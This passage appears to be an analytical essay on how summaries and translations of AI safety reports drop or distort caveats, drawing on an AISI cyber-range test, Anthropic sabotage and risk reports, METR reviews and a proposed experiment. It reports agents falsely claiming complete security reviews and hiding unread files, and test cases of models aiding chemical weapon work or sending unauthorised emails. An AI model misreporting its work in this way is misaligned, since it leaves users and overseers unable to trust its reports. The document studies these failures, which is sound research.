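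A specialist might also want to know that Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. A one-sentence summary can't include every caveat, so the writer has to decide which omissions would change a reader's conclusion.

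### A cyber test with unusual conditions

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it has no deliberate way in. A model had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research systems, without any hints.

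GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. "Every completed run" is an impressive result but does not mean "always". A model with a true success rate of 78% would still win 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries:

> 0.78¹² ≈ 5%

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that limit the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without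 first breaking into the outer machines.

Other caveats suggest instead that the results may understate what the models can do. AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's view that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog".

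These summaries are constructed too:

| Constructed summary | Kind | Caveat lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models could break into a simulated network only because they had no safeguards, no defenders to face and a head start. | Falsely reassuring | AISI did not test whether they would fail without these advantages, and thinks they can probably do more than it showed |
| OpenAI's newest models can break into well-defended company networks without human help. | Falsely alarming | The network was simulated, safeguards were off, nobody was defending it and the models had extra access |
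| With safeguards off, no active defenders and more starting access than intended, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. | Faithful | None of the main ones |

The falsely reassuring summary includes three of the conditions that made the test easier, but the word "only" wrongly presents an untested question as a negative result. A check that counted the surviving caveats would still score this summary highly.

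Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, kept both sets of caveats. Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but also told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

News coverage of the test shows how small choices can change readers' impression of a result. Engadget's headline gave the time of the fastest run, just over five hours, although the article explains that the median run took about 15 hours. Mathur's Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quoted AISI in full on the extra access but called the simulated network "weakly defended", a phrase AISI had used for an earlier and easier test. This mistake makes the result look less impressive than it was.

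CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* includes AISI's remark that readers should interpret the evidence of progress with nuance. It also explains that the results show what the models could do with access to internal systems, not whether the public versions could break into a real network, and it uses "ar putea" for "could" both times. This is one article, and a person may well have translated it, so it shows only that the caveats can survive translation.

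### Why earlier findings give no single prediction

If models usually strengthen hedged claims, it might seem that they should make safety results sound more alarming. But strengthening can push a reader either way, depending on what the claim is about. These examples are constructed:

| Source | Strengthened rewrite | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The model may help beginners plan an attack. | The model helps beginners plan an attack. | More alarm |
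| The safeguards probably block such requests. | The safeguards block such requests. | More reassurance |
| We found no sign of hidden goals. | The model has no hidden goals. | More reassurance |

A judge model that compared certainty would record all three as the same kind of error. A model that always strengthened claims would make a risk report that mostly argued risks were low sound safer, and would make a cyber test sound more frightening. To know whether readers end up too calm or too worried, researchers would have to record what each claim implies about danger as well as how sure it sounds.

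The topic could also affect whether a model strengthens or weakens a claim. Models tend to strengthen ordinary hedged science, but Zahraei and colleagues found that they soften or reverse firm claims they reject, especially on safety topics. Those topics included health misinformation, so the finding may not apply to reports about AI. It could apply if a model learned from older text that AI systems cannot break into hardened networks, or if the name GPT-6.2 Astra did not appear in its training data. Such a model might add doubt to AISI's result or treat the report as fiction, which would counteract the general tendency to strengthen claims.

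Risk reports also use finer grades of doubt than most papers. The headings in Anthropic's report call some things "somewhat unlikely", others "unlikely" and others "very unlikely". They describe harm from one kind of misalignment as "likely to be mitigated" and harm from another as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A summariser that wrote only "unlikely" and "likely" would keep a hedge in every sentence but lose these distinctions, making some claims stronger and others weaker.

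In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed the report in March and agreed with that rating. PulseAugur, a website that collects AI news, carries a summary of the review written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and now dated model. The summary preserves METR's doubts with the words "potentially" and "possibility". But it reports the risk as "low", which is higher than "very low", and leaves out "not negligible".

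The other summary is a list of bullet points at the top of NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. According to one bullet, the AI "assisted in chemical weapon development". The article later quotes Anthropic's own wording, which was "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development" during newly developed tests. The same bullet mentions unauthorised emails but omits that they occurred in "some rare instances". Whether a person or a language model wrote the bullet, a reader who read only that would be far more alarmed than the quoted text justifies.

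### Agents that claimed to have read everything

Developers and their customers increasingly ask AI agents to do reviews themselves, such as auditing the security of a company's code. The agent's final message is then a small safety report, and its most important caveat is often what the agent did not check.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents include that caveat. It tested 12 models on five review tasks: a security audit, a check of a cloud system's configuration, a decision on whether to release payment software, a review of mathematical proofs and a planning brief for a software team. Each model did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, giving 1,140 runs in total. The material was always short enough for the model to take in at once. The prompts asked the agents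 to report how they had scoped the review, and did not pressure them to exaggerate.

The team used each run's log to work out which files the agent had seen. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log, so any errors were likely to favour the agent. If any files were unread, a judge model compared the agent's report with a list of them.

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs, because it either falsely claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not disclose that the review was incomplete (27.5%). The table shows five of the models.

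| Model | Runs with unread files | Of those: false claim | Gap not disclosed | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

In two-thirds of its incomplete runs, Grok-4.6 left readers to assume that it had read everything. Counting only false statements would make it look fairly honest.

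Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The extra misses were probably caused by the unopened files rather than by the false claim itself. An agent that reported skipping files might have missed just as many defects, but its reader would have known to check the remaining files.

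This is evidence about dropped caveats rather than hedges in rewriting, because the agents were describing their own work and had no author's wording to preserve. It does suggest that an agent given a long risk report as a set of files might skip the file that contains the limitations and still present its summary as complete. Research agents that cite pages they have not opened already do something similar.

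### When the safety report itself overstates

Critics of company reports argue that the conclusions can be firmer than the evidence behind them. If so, even a summary that copied every hedge would pass the company's overconfidence on to the reader.

METR has made this criticism in detail. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the report did not adequately support this conclusion. After the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid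 slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" how much AI development at the company was speeding up.

The structure of the August report shows how hard such overstatement can be to spot from outside. Anthropic concludes that severe, widespread misalignment that it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Under that heading are four supporting claims, two of which reach only "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". This could be sound reasoning, because several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Suppose that the odds of misalignment started at even and that each argument on its own would cut them to a third, which leaves a probability of 25%. If the four arguments are independent, the combined odds are:

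> (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, or a probability of about 1%

If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the model did not recognise the tests, they may provide little more evidence than one would, and the probability stays close to 25%. (The numbers are invented.) "Very unlikely" fits the first case but not the second. A summary that reported "very unlikely" would be faithful in both cases, but its reader could not tell which one applied.

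Published evaluation results often omit details that a reader would need, so a summariser can't preserve them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, covering tests of general ability as well as safety. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, though this doesn't prove that the results are inflated. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

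Outside reviews fill some of these gaps, but they are also incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers can't see much of the evidence behind them. Reviewers may also choose to leave things out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that it had omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

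METR objected to the support Anthropic gave for its February conclusion but did not show that the risk was high, and both of its reviews of the August report agreed that the risk had been low. Safety documents can also openly understate danger, as AISI did when it called its own result a minimum. A summariser therefore should not routinely make a company's claims sound weaker. It is better to keep the claim as written and report any outside review separately. The summary should also say whose judgement the claim is ("Anthropic considers the risk very low" rather than "The risk is very low"), because the company was assessing its own products.

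### An experiment that could answer the question

The existing methods could test safety documents directly with a few changes. Researchers could take 540 short passages, each containing a main result and its caveats, from at least 60 system cards, risk reports, government tests and outside reviews. Before anyone summarised the passages, two safety specialists would list the caveats whose loss would change a reader's conclusion, and mark whether each loss would make the result sound more alarming or more reassuring.

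Five or more current models would then summarise every passage in one sentence of up to 50 words. Ninety science journalists and safety researchers could each summarise six passages under the same instructions, without help from a model, which would give one human summary per passage. Raters would check each summary against the list without knowing who or what had written it. The main measure would be the share of summaries that lost at least one key caveat, split by whether the loss made the result sound more alarming or more reassuring. Two separate scores would cover changes in certainty and the number of added claims, such as the "only" in the constructed AISI summary.

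The number of passages follows from the size of the difference worth detecting. Suppose that people lose a key caveat in 30% of summaries and a model does so in 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

> (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353 summaries

Summaries by the same person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number by different people. If each person writes six summaries and the correlation between one person's summaries is 0.1, the required number of summaries rises by half, to about 530. A pilot study should check both assumptions first.

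A second set of 200 passages would show whether a model strengthens claims in general or is responding to the topic. The researchers would write each passage in two versions with the same hedges and opposite results, such as "the model probably could disable its monitor" and "the model probably could not disable its monitor". A model that overstates claims in general would drop "probably" equally often from both versions. If it dropped the word mostly from one version, the result being reported would be affecting whether it kept the hedge. The researchers could also vary the developer's name to test whether a model describes results about its own maker more gently.

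Readers should judge some of the summaries too, since a caveat matters only if it changes what people believe. For each of 120 passages, one group would read the original and another would read a summary. Both groups would then estimate, for example, how likely the model is to succeed against a company with a security team. People's estimates vary widely, so each text would need about 11 readers.

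For translation, professional translators and the same models could put 120 of the English passages into German and Chinese, and 120 passages from Chinese safety documents into English. As in the corpus proposed for human translators, translating in both directions would separate losses in translation from differences between the languages, and bilingual raters would look for added hedges and caveats as well as missing ones. With 120 passages in each direction, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more between models and translators. It would miss a small loss of hedges but should detect one as large as Belem and colleagues found in news rewrites.
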